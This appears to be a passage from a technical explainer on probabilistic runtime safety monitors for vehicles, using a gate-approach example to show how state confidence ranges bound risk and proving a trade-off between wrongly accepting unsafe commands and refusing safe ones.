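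In the gate example, suppose the vehicle is moving at 4 m/s and a sensor shows with 95% confidence that the gate is at least 12 m away. If the gate is that far away, the vehicle can coast for one second and still have the 8 m it needs to stop. For the next second, the monitor can therefore certify every command from full braking to coasting. These commands can be unsafe only if the gate is closer than 12 m, which has a probability of at most 5%. This bound covers all the commands together, however many the monitor checks, because their safety depends on the same distance.

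The confidence level must apply to the whole state. If the monitor uses a separate 95% range for each of 13 independent variables, the probability that all 13 ranges are correct is only 51%. Risk also adds up from one check to the next, so Wan and colleagues recommend a range for the state that holds throughout the run with a stated probability. They combine it with a fixed calculation that accepts only commands that are safe for every state in the range. The total risk is then at most the probability that the range is ever wrong plus the remaining risk in the fallback's safety proof. This limit holds only if the planner cannot send commands that bypass the monitor.

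### When the sensors cannot tell safe from unsafe

If the monitor can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one, it must sometimes accept a dangerous command or refuse a safe one. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how far any method can avoid both errors. Take two states, x and x′, and a command that is safe in x but not in x′. Three numbers describe the monitor's situation:

- α is the highest probability, in state x′, that the certified set contains an unsafe command.
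- β is the highest probability, in state x, that the monitor refuses the safe command.
- δ measures how well the monitor's observations distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference that x and x′ can make to the probability of any event the monitor could observe. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

The theorem states that

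α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In state x, the monitor accepts the command with probability at least 1 − β. Its decision depends only on its observations and its own random choices, so the probability of accepting is at most δ lower in x′, which makes it at least 1 − β − δ. Accepting the command in x′ is an error, so α must be at least 1 − β − δ.

Suppose the gate vehicle has reached the last point where it can stop, and continuing is safe only if a lock is holding the gate open. If the camera can't see the lock, δ is 0, and a monitor that wrongly continues at most 1% of the time must refuse at least 99% of the approaches in which the lock is engaged. A lock sensor that raises δ to 0.9 reduces that minimum to 9%. Without better information, no change to the threshold or the learning algorithm can get below these minimums while keeping to the 1% limit.

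Safe operation is still possible under the theorem. The designer can build the gate so that it cannot close while a vehicle approaches, which removes the dangerous state. The vehicle can also choose a command that is safe in both states, such as slowing down early enough that it can still stop. If no such command exists, the monitor has to hand control to the fallback.

Collecting more observations can increase δ, but only if the two states affect the sensors differently. For example, if a gate's lock is hidden from the camera, a hundred pictures provide no more information about the lock than one. Even useful observations take time, and a vehicle moving at 4 m/s while it collects them loses 4 m of stopping room every second.
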